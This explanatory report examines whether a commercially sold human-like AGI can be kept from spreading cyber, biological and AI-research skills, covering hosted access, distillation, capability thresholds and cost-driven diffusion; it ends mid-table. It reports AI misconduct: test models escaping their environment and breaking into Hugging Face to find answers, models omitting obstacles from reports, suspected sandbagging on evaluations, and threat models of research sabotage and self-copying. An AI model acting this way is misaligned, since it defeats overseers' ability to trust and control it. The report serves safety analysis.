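# Keeping a commercially available human-like AGI from spreading dangerous skills: what can be done and what it costs

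## What the question asks, and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the range of mental work that a person can. A human-like AGI is about as capable as a skilled adult. It can write software, read the scientific literature, operate a computer and carry out a project with many steps. Such a system is worth a lot of money, so a company that builds one will want to sell it.

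Some of a human-like AGI's skills could do great harm. An AGI that can find a flaw in a hospital's network for the hospital to fix can also find it for someone who wants to break in. A dangerous skill is an ability of an AI system that removes a real obstacle to an actor causing severe harm. The usual examples are attacking software, designing pathogens and improving AI systems. A skill spreads when people or AI systems that did not have it become able to use it, by any route. For example, a customer might use the skill through an app, a thief might copy the system, or a rival might train a second system on its answers.

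The question is whether a developer can sell the AGI and still keep its dangerous skills from spreading, and if so, how and at whose expense. These goals are in tension because selling an AI system spreads skills. The seller wants to spread most of them as widely as possible but withhold a few, which often draw on the same knowledge as the rest.

### What "prevent" can mean

People use "prevent" for three different aims, and a measure that serves one of them can be useless for another.

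The strictest aim is that nobody outside the developer ever gets the skill. Every route has to stay closed indefinitely, and a single leaked copy is enough to fail. The skill has also spread if a competitor trains its own model and the same skill turns up in it, even if nothing leaked from the first developer. No developer can promise to meet this aim alone, since it controls only its own models.

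A more modest aim is to delay the spread of a skill that the developer assumes will become common sooner or later. Suppose a model is very good at finding software flaws. If software makers have it six months before criminals have anything as good, they can repair many flaws in that time. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a skill's first appearance and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. Its value depends on what defenders do with it and on the skill. For example, a software company can ship a repair within days, while new vaccine capacity takes far longer to build.

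The remaining aim is exclusion, which means keeping the skill from particular actors while others use it freely. Pharmacies treat morphine this way. Exclusion can succeed with thousands of users if the developer can tell which of them should have the skill and those users do not pass it on.

The evidence needed to judge a developer's claim depends on the developer's aim. One counterexample refutes a claim to have stopped a skill from spreading for good. Checking a claim of delay requires dates, and checking a claim of exclusion requires some account of who got access. The fact that a free equivalent will probably exist within a year is a strong objection to a promise to stop the skill, but hardly an objection to a promise to delay it by a year.

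### The technical terms

A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers are good. The weights are stored in an ordinary file. For example, *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) mentions that a phone often stores its own copy of the model used for its camera app's face filter. The paper stresses that weights are both information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool that people can use on a suitable computer. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it.

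A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights. Under hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, and customers reach it through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. When someone asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe, for example, their phone sends the question and shows the answer, while the weights stay in the data centre. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A student can then run a small model on a laptop without an internet connection, and the developer cannot see what she asks or take the model back.

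Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it writes drafts in the firm's style. The same technique can teach a model something its developer deliberately left out. This is one of Shevlane's reasons for doubting that limits built into a model will survive once its weights are public.

Distillation transfers a skill from one model, the teacher, to another, the student, by training the student on the teacher's outputs. It doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. A shop that wants a cheap customer-service bot could put 50,000 typical questions to a large hosted model, save the answers, and train a small model to answer in the same way. This is a problem for anyone who relies on hosted access to contain a skill, because hosting protects only the weights, which the shop doesn't need.

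Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to keep dangerous skills from users. For example, a chatbot may decline to write a threatening letter, or a provider may close an abusive account. Another safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks the dangerous ones. An email spam filter is a classifier, and it can make the same two kinds of mistake as any other: it lets some junk through, and it sometimes sends a real message, such as a job offer, to the spam folder. With hosted access, the provider runs the classifier and the customer cannot remove it, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without one.

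### Why an AGI is unlike an expert for hire

Societies already live with people who have dangerous skills. Virologists, locksmiths and penetration testers (specialists whom companies pay to break into their own systems) all sell their work openly. This is tolerable largely because experts are scarce and slow. A virologist needs many years of training and can work for only a few clients at a time. She could also lose her career and her liberty if she helps the wrong one.

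Software is not scarce in this way. Anyone with the weights can make as many copies of the expert as they want, each for little more than the cost of the computers that run it. Shevlane adds that someone who hands over information of this kind cannot later revoke it, and that recipients can pass it on to people the giver would never have chosen.

A hosted model also serves many people at once. If one request in a million comes from someone who intends grave harm, a human consultant will probably never receive one in a whole career, but a service that handles a hundred million requests a day will receive about a hundred of them daily. Often there will be only a short conversation from which to judge the person's intent.

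Skills can also spread through teaching. A human expert passes on a skill slowly, to a few apprentices, but machines can pool what they learn. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers can train on millions of miles of driving a day from the whole fleet. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can similarly pass skills from one company's model to another's. An AGI that is competent at AI research could itself write the training program and prepare the examples for the student model.

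Software is easier to control than a person in one respect. The provider of a hosted model can record every conversation, change the model's behaviour for all customers overnight, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful, whereas nobody can make virologists forget a technique. Whether an AGI is easier or harder to govern than a human expert therefore depends largely on who holds the weights.

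### Where the question came from

Drexler was writing at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford when most work on very capable AI imagined a single agent with its own goals. He described something closer to an industry, in which AI systems offer a growing range of services, including the development of new services. He argued for this last service from the assumption that progress in AI lets people automate every human task step by step. If so, it will also let them automate AI research, because the parts people still do by hand are human tasks.

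Drexler thought that, in this picture, the problem of what AI systems might choose to do looks relatively tractable, and the more prominent concern is what people might choose to do with them. He warned that such services could empower bad actors, and he expected the capacity for AI research to be spread widely, outside anybody's "box". This could make a skill hard to contain, because a customer who cannot buy it directly may be able to buy the service that builds it.

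Shevlane, also at Oxford, started from a debate about which models, code and papers researchers should release and which they should hold back. He thought this choice was too crude, because researchers can't release an amount of "how to" knowledge that allows only good uses. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its researchers worried about offensive outputs, so they published the model without the final piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had a working chatbot. Shevlane proposed that developers control access to the tool instead of handing over the model, and he called this structured access. OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a website and an API, was an early case.

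### Whether an AGI is already on sale

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It said a limited set of organisations would get the model first, followed over the next few days by ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, API users, and customers of the Microsoft and Amazon clouds. The model is therefore commercially available, as the question assumes, but people disagree about whether it is a human-like AGI.

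Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). He called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", in a passage from The New Stack reproduced in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials contain no formal claim. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that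 AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

The best independent evidence is in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of general intelligence in which a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In a set-up that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a step change but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world.

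Part of the disagreement is over what AGI means. OpenAI's Charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The evidence that Astra meets that standard looks weak, since Business Standard reports that it scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. ARC Prize instead defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

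The choice between these definitions affects containment. If AGI is defined by the work a system can already do, a developer can try to remove a dangerous skill, but if it is defined by the ability to learn, a customer with a good textbook may be able to teach the system that skill again. The closer a system comes to ARC Prize's definition, the less protection the gaps in its knowledge provide.

Later claims have been bigger but have not settled the matter. By mid-November OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which the commentator Zvi ranks close together in *AI #195*. Then Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI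 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said superintelligence had arrived, and that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI still cannot drive a car as most 17-year-olds learn to in 20 hours of practice. Nobody had checked the proof by 23 November, when Giella (2026) wrote about it in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. In early December Altman predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Musk and Altman both sell AI systems, and neither offered a test that could prove him wrong.

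The containment problem can be addressed without waiting for an answer. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to Fried, this means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says that in testing Astra found and used two such flaws in V8, the engine inside Google's browser. The company still put Astra on the market, but reserved its most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Business Standard describes this policy of exclusion as holding "for now". By December OpenAI and Amazon were offering companies a dedicated model, GPT-6 Cyber, for finding and fixing flaws in software.

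## Choosing which skills to restrict

A developer cannot filter its training data, vet its customers or build a classifier until it knows which skills it wants to restrict. Drawing up the list is hard because current models have many abilities that would have surprised an expert five years ago, and most of these abilities are harmless.

### A test for dangerous skills

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, distinguishes an impressive skill from a dangerous capability in its guide *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. A skill becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". For example, a model can write ten thousand political posts in an afternoon, but swaying an election also takes an audience and a platform, which the model does not supply.

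CSIS describes the problem in terms of gates and ladders. A gate is the point beyond which a specific harm becomes feasible for a specific actor. The actor reaches it by climbing a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and AI can add more. The height of a gate measures only how hard it is to reach, not how severe the harm would be.

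Suppose a developer is wondering whether to restrict its model's skill at finding software flaws. It could work through the test like this:

1. **Name the harm.** "Cyberattacks" is too vague. "A criminal gang shuts down a regional hospital network for a week" is specific enough to analyse.
2. **List the obstacles.** The gang has to find a way in, write code that exploits it, move through the network without setting off alarms, lock the systems, and collect a ransom without leaving a trail.
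3. **Find the obstacle that the AI removes.** A model that finds flaws and writes exploits helps the gang get in. It doesn't launder the money.
4. **Ask whose obstacle it was.** An intelligence agency already employs people who find flaws, so it gains some speed. A gang that can only run other people's programs gains a skill it never had.
5. **Compare the AI with the tools the actor already has.** If the hospital runs old software with well-known flaws, free hacking tools will get the gang in anyway. If the software is up to date, the gang needs a flaw that nobody has reported, and the model may be its only way to find one.

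CSIS would also have the developer record which human work and physical constraints remain, and whether the same skill strengthens the defence.

The actor in step 4 can be the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and they completed most of the steps on the ladder on their own.

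Step 5 is the easiest to abuse because its result depends heavily on which tools count as already available. A new model may seem to add a lot of danger if the developer compares it with a search engine, but it will nearly always seem to add little if the comparison is with a rival's product from last month. If two companies each use the other's models as the baseline, their models could become much more dangerous over time without any single release seeming to add much.

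The answers also go out of date. A model that explains how to assemble a virus is less dangerous while companies that sell custom DNA check their customers' orders. If those checks lapsed, the same model would become more dangerous.

### Turning the test into thresholds

No developer can repeat this analysis for each customer, so developers set capability thresholds in advance. These are the levels of skill at which they must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The framework covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities at two levels, High and Critical.

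Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (working attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) for many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

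This wording omits much of the five-step test, since it doesn't specify an actor or a harm, but it is a reasonable shortcut. A model that needs no human help removes the need for expertise whoever the customer is, and testers can check for the skill using only computers and software. However, a model that needs occasional guidance from an expert might make a competent gang ten times faster and still fall below Critical.

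Anthropic's definition included who would be using the model. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, describes the threshold that applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had to judge whether the model could "significantly help" relatively ordinary people, such as those with an undergraduate science education, to make or obtain biological weapons and use them. The baseline was what the same people could do with a search engine and the internet. Anthropic's more recent levels for chemical and biological weapons distinguish help with known kinds of weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2).

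A threshold also needs a standard of proof, and both companies have acted before they were sure. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and that it was pausing internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

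The evidence OpenAI collected in between shows what applying a threshold involves. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in Google's V8 browser engine. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. The expert tests are the most convincing evidence because they come close to what the threshold describes and used flaws nobody had found before, so memorised answers would not have helped.

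### Biology

Biology is the easiest of the three skills to restrict because the dangerous part is fairly narrow. A model can explain photosynthesis, help a plant breeder, interpret a blood test and suggest cancer drugs without describing how to make or spread a pathogen. A restriction mostly hinders a small group, such as virologists and vaccine developers, whose ordinary work resembles the dangerous part.

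The boundary is not perfectly clear. In August 2026 researchers used AI models to write thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. According to CSIS, they made and tested nearly 300 and got 16 working viruses. Such viruses could become treatments for infections, but designing a whole viral genome is a skill to monitor. For now it requires specially trained models, DNA synthesis, extensive laboratory screening and expert staff, so it is of very little use to a novice.

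There is dispute over how much current models help novices with more familiar biology, and the answer depends on what researchers measure. In one study that CSIS cites, people without expertise tried to write feasible laboratory instructions for producing live virus. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about 34% of the AI group did, not 47%.

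But the participants only wrote instructions and didn't have to make them work. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested the physical part in a randomized trial, in which 153 novices attempted a task with several stages in a laboratory, some of them with help from mid-2025 AI models. Random assignment prevented the keenest or most able participants from choosing the AI for themselves. CSIS reports that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the whole sequence.

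The models seem to have removed one obstacle, writing the plan, but not others. Someone who has never handled cells will contaminate them, misjudge when they are ready, or not notice that a step has gone wrong, and a good written answer helps less with these problems than with an exam.

But a null result from a trial of this size does not prove that AI had no effect. If novices had a 50% chance of passing each stage of a five-stage task, and AI raised this to 60%, the share who finished all five stages would rise from about 3% to about 8%. With 153 people in two equal groups, roughly two people would finish without AI and six with it. The trial would probably not detect this effect, even though AI had more than doubled the success rate, because a difference of about four people could easily be luck.

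The trial also tested only novices, with models that are now more than a year old. CSIS thinks the greater concern may be a well-equipped laboratory or a technically capable insider, who already has the materials and hands-on skill. What they lack might be the kind of advice that models are good at giving. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that models outperformed experts on certain troubleshooting tasks in biology and chemistry. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot of mid-2025 could not turn most amateurs into virus makers, but it is weak evidence about everyone else.

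### Programming

A developer can withhold a narrow area of biology and lose few customers, but it would lose many by withholding programming, which is a large part of what it sells. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "cleaner code" and better websites, and reports a coding benchmark on which Sol, the cheaper model, comes within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI rates both models Critical in cybersecurity, so the dangerous skill is available in its everyday model as well as its most expensive one, and Astra's higher price doesn't limit who can get it.

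Offensive and defensive skills are hard to separate because attackers and defenders both start by finding flaws. For example, a program that displays photographs might set aside memory based on the size recorded in each image file. If the recorded size is too small and the program doesn't check it, the extra data spills into neighbouring memory. Once a model finds the missing check in the code, the program's maker can add one line to fix it, but an attacker can craft a photograph whose extra data contains instructions for the victim's computer to run.

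Forbidding the model to write exploits, while still letting it find flaws, would stop some attackers but also hinder defenders. A company with 400 reported flaws would have little idea which to fix first, because the surest way to learn which ones an intruder could use is to try exploiting them. It would also want to run the attack again after a repair to see whether it now fails.

A restriction could instead depend on the target, so that the model would attack only the customer's own systems. This rule is sensible, but the model often can't tell who owns a system. An attacker can copy a company's software to his own computer, claim to have written it, and ask for a security review. Much of the world's important software is open source, so he doesn't need to steal it. This is why developers tend to instead limit who can use the strongest version, as OpenAI has done with Astra.

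CSIS argues that policy should not restrict these models too tightly and should ensure defenders can use them before attackers do. There is some evidence that the skill helps defenders. Systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. But these cases don't show that defence gains more than attack. A patch protects people only once they install it, and a hospital may wait months for a quiet weekend to update its machines. The case for restricting the skill is strongest between a patch's release and its installation.

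### AI research

In OpenAI's framework, "AI self-improvement" means skill at AI research: finding out why a training run failed, speeding up the software that trains a model, or teaching an existing model something new. *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, an article on the Polish news site GeekWeek, describes a model at the High level as able to give real help with developing the next generations of AI and to speed up that work. Such a model might propose improvements to code, training or design, but it would still need human supervision.

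On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model rated High in AI self-improvement that it has made available outside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that Sol, released the same day, did not reach that level. Within about a week, paying subscribers began to receive a ChatGPT version of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI also rates High. Any developer can now buy access to the skill through the API for $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens.

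OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, has a chapter on the tests behind the rating. Zvi quotes its descriptions of five of them:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output |
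| NanoGPT | Cut the time it takes to train a small language model from scratch to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train and refine a machine learning model on competition data, for ranking against reference solutions |

OpenAI calls the tests on debugging and chip programs "Initial Stage" and the other three "Secondary Stage". The Secondary Stage tests are closer to a whole research project, since the model has to choose an approach, run it and improve on the result. Zvi describes the NanoGPT score as "a huge jump" and thinks it shows how quickly AI goes from "not that helpful" to "very helpful" once it is good enough at a task. He doubts that the five tests give a great picture by themselves, but finds them adequate alongside OpenAI's experience using the model internally.

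By the CSIS standard, these tests show only that the model has an impressive skill. They measure what the model can do, mostly against reference solutions, but not what any particular person could do with the model that he couldn't do before. To call the skill dangerous, OpenAI needs to explain how it leads to harm.

Zvi quotes two such accounts from the system card. In one, the model corrupts research that later decisions rely on, for example by altering test results, producing unsuitable training data, planting weaknesses in research software, or misleading researchers about their experiments. In the other, a research agent obtains credentials or model weights and operates without authorisation. Both are plausible. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that models increasingly shape and monitor the development of their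 successors, so a model that altered a few numbers or hid an inconvenient result could do damage without doing anything dramatic. OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, which is a mild form of the same problem.

Both accounts concern the model's own conduct in research work. Neither involves a customer who asks for help with AI research, receives it, and uses it to do harm. OpenAI writes that its safeguards for GPT-6.2 address "deliberate misuse by malicious actors" as well as unauthorised actions by the models, and it has strengthened its protections against distillation. But it promises only in general terms to guard against misuse, and does not describe a specific threat with an actor, an obstacle and a harm.

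Suppose a small criminal group wants a model that writes exploits and never refuses. It can download an open-weight model and rent chips, but it lacks the expertise to prepare training examples, run the training and work out why attempts fail. A hosted model that is good at AI research could supply that expertise, and PostTrainBench Lite measures a very similar skill. A large AI company would gain much less because it already employs people who can do the work. A group trying to train a frontier model from scratch would also gain little because it would still lack the chips and money.

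If this is right, AI research skill differs from the others on the list because it can undo restrictions on them. A developer might keep exploit-writing out of its own model but still sell a customer the help needed to train another model to write exploits. Ordinary customers need the same help, such as a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts. Restricting certain uses would therefore be more practical than restricting the whole skill, for example by refusing to help when the training examples are working exploits.

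OpenAI's larger fear is of fully autonomous recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a company post from before the GPT-6.2 release as saying "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today." In the post, OpenAI warns that if it does happen, AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise. This harm is much more severe than a criminal's homemade hacking model, but it is further away, and few customers could cause it. A threshold written for it may overlook the smaller harm that customers can already cause.

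### Two ways to be wrong

Developers can restrict a skill that would have done no harm. Anthropic may have done this with Claude Opus 4. Adler, who formerly led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, concedes that few people want to attack others with biological weapons and that laboratory materials may be a bigger obstacle than Anthropic believed, but he doesn't think it likely that Anthropic was mistaken. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from around the same time, makes it somewhat more likely that Anthropic was mistaken about novices. Its decision was still defensible, because it had claimed only that it could not rule out the danger, and the trial's results came months later.

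This error mostly harms legitimate users. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its checks could slow or stop defensive security work, and even tasks that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity. If a hospital's security team loses a day to a false alarm, the checks have made the hospital a little less safe, even though they are meant to protect it.

The opposite error is to miss a dangerous skill because the tests understate it. A model's score depends on how well testers use it and on the instructions, tools and time they give it. A determined criminal who spends six months with a model may find abilities that testers missed in a week. Adler thought it unclear whether Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 to the limits of its abilities.

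Another difficulty is that newer models may recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra had. The newer model's biology results are hard to reconcile. In OpenAI's own tests, it did slightly worse than its predecessor at the High level and slightly better at the Critical level. Two outside evaluators also tested it. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Zvi's best guess is that the model noticed the tests and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

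He may be right, but the results could also differ because the evaluators used different tests and because a new model often improves at some tasks and gets worse at others. The disagreement is a good reason not to treat the lowest score as the model's true level. A developer could train the model a little further on the tasks where it did badly. If its score rises sharply after a few examples, it probably already had the skill.

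Tests can also overstate a skill. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might have come partly from memory, which is why OpenAI built the newer version of the test. A developer that relied on old, public tests could restrict skills a model only appeared to have because it had memorised the answers, and miss skills that nobody had written a test for.

Which error is worse depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer can correct either error in a hosted model, though it can't take back what customers have already learned. It can't recall published weights. A doubtful result that justifies a cautious hosted launch may therefore be enough to rule out publishing the same model's weights.

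## Estimating how, and how fast, a skill spreads

A developer that has chosen which skills to restrict needs to know how long a restriction can last. That depends on who wants the skill and how they could get it. A criminal gang with three ways to get an exploit-writing model will use the quickest, so blocking only the two slower ways does not delay the gang.

### Five routes

The system can do the task for a user who never learns how. The Firefox browser's code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive the update containing it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, summarises an October 2026 test of whether a model could exploit this. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch's researchers knew what to ask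 for, so the result doesn't show that a novice could do the same.

The system can also teach the user. A trainee penetration tester might spend her evenings asking a model how attacks work and practising on deliberately flawed programs made for students. After a year she no longer needs the model, and she keeps the skill even if the provider closes her account. Skills spread slowly this way when they depend on practice, as laboratory work does.

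Another model can learn from the system's outputs, a technique called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of "distilling" Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

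A fourth route opens when the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Moonshot launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Theft gives the weights to fewer people than publication does, at least at first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) lists competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

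Finally, others can develop the skill independently as costs fall. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed that it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price by training its own model, without OpenAI's weights.

Skills often spread by several routes in a row. One company might distil a skill from a hosted model into a new model and publish the new model's weights. A stranger might then download them and have the model do the task. The stranger's total wait is the sum of the delays at each step. The original developer can try to slow the distillation, but it cannot control the later steps.

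### Systems that spread their own skills

In all of these cases, a person decides to pass on a skor take it. A capable AI agent might also make that decision itself. The easy way for it to spread a skill is to share what it has learned. For example, an agent that works out how to get past a login page can leave instructions in a shared file, and any agent that reads the file can follow them without further training.

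Copying itself is harder, since the agent would need to obtain its own weights, find and pay for computers powerful enough to run them, and avoid being shut down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on separate parts of this process in controlled conditions, and models became much better at these parts between 2023 and 2025. AISI cautions that the tests are simplified. A model that completes the parts in a test environment may still be unable to combine them on the open internet, where companies check who is renting their computers and disable suspicious accounts.

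For now this possibility adds little to an estimate of how fast a skill will spread, because the other routes are quicker and people already use them. It does matter for how a developer runs its own models, since the ones that broke into Hugging Face had already escaped their test environment.

### What falling costs do

No single developer can close the route of independent development, so the speed of that route limits how long a skill can stay rare. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe it with a simple model that has two steps. Money buys compute, the calculations used in training, and better chips provide more calculations per dollar. Compute then buys performance, and better algorithms provide more performance per calculation. If a developer invests *i* dollars, its model's performance is

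*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ turns dollars into compute and *f*ₐ turns compute into performance. Both functions improve over time. The paper calls their combined effect compute efficiency, and it follows what happens when this efficiency rises.

One result is the access effect, where a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. The other is the performance effect, where a given budget buys more performance each year, so the richest developers also move ahead. Suppose only one company can afford to train a model that finds unknown flaws in browsers. A few years later a university can too, but by then the company has a model that does something harder.

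Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will usually encounter dangerous skills first, which gives them a chance to test for those skills and warn others. More and more actors will then be able to reproduce the skills. The researchers mention an important exception for some specialised models that need little compute. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute as training GPT-3. Large developers may therefore have no head start at all on a biological skill that depends on such a tool.

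The leaders also keep their advantage only while better performance is useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has barely improved them since, so everyone else has caught up. Something similar could happen with a piece of software once models can find every flaw in it. Defenders would then have no better model than attackers, although they might be able to run more copies.

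### How long a smaller actor waits

The access effect can be turned into a rough waiting time. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a dangerous skill first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train, a smaller actor has $10 million to spend, and the cost of reaching the same skill falls by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years the cost is $1 billion divided by *g*ᵗ. The smaller actor can afford it once the cost has fallen a hundredfold, so

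*t* = ln(100) / ln(*g*).

If *g* is 3, the cost is about $333 million after one year, $111 million after two, $37 million after three and $12 million after four. It reaches $10 million after about 4.2 years. The table shows how the wait changes with the rate and the actor's budget.

| Smaller actor's budget | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
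| $10 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| $10,000 | 10.5 years | 6.4 years | 4.2 years |

An actor's budget has a fairly small effect on how long it waits. At *g* = 3, an actor with a tenth of another's budget waits only 2.1 years longer.

The historical cases in the paper suggest that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 to 4 a year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year. Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 implies about 3.2. Broader trends give a similar figure. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the compute needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months, which together cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

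This is thin evidence for a frontier model in 2026. The cases are old, two of them concern recognising photographs, and one is a company's claim about its own product. They also include only the cost of computing, not staff, data or failed experiments. Pilz and colleagues (2025) point out that algorithms usually improve through separate inventions rather than smoothly, so an actor might wait two years with little change and then see the cost fall sharply.

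The rates of 6 and 16 are assumptions with no comparable record behind them, but they are worth considering because AI systems now do some of the research that makes training cheaper. The smaller actor's budget may also grow. If *g* is 3 and the budget doubles every year, the actor catches up in 2.6 years, the same time it would take with a fixed budget and a *g* of 6.

The rate could also be much lower for outsiders than for the leaders. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. If the leaders kept every algorithmic improvement secret and nobody else rediscovered any, outsiders would gain only from cheaper chips. At the hardware trend above, *g* would be about 1.4, and the actor with $10 million would wait around 13 years. People change jobs and different teams often have the same idea, so secrecy is never that complete, but it is clearly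 worth protecting methods as well as weights.

### The lag people have measured

The open-weight lag is the time from when a skill first appears in a closed model to when it appears in a model anyone can download. It has been far shorter than these waits. The main figures from 2026 come from Epoch AI, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

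| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models since January, general index | 4 months on average |
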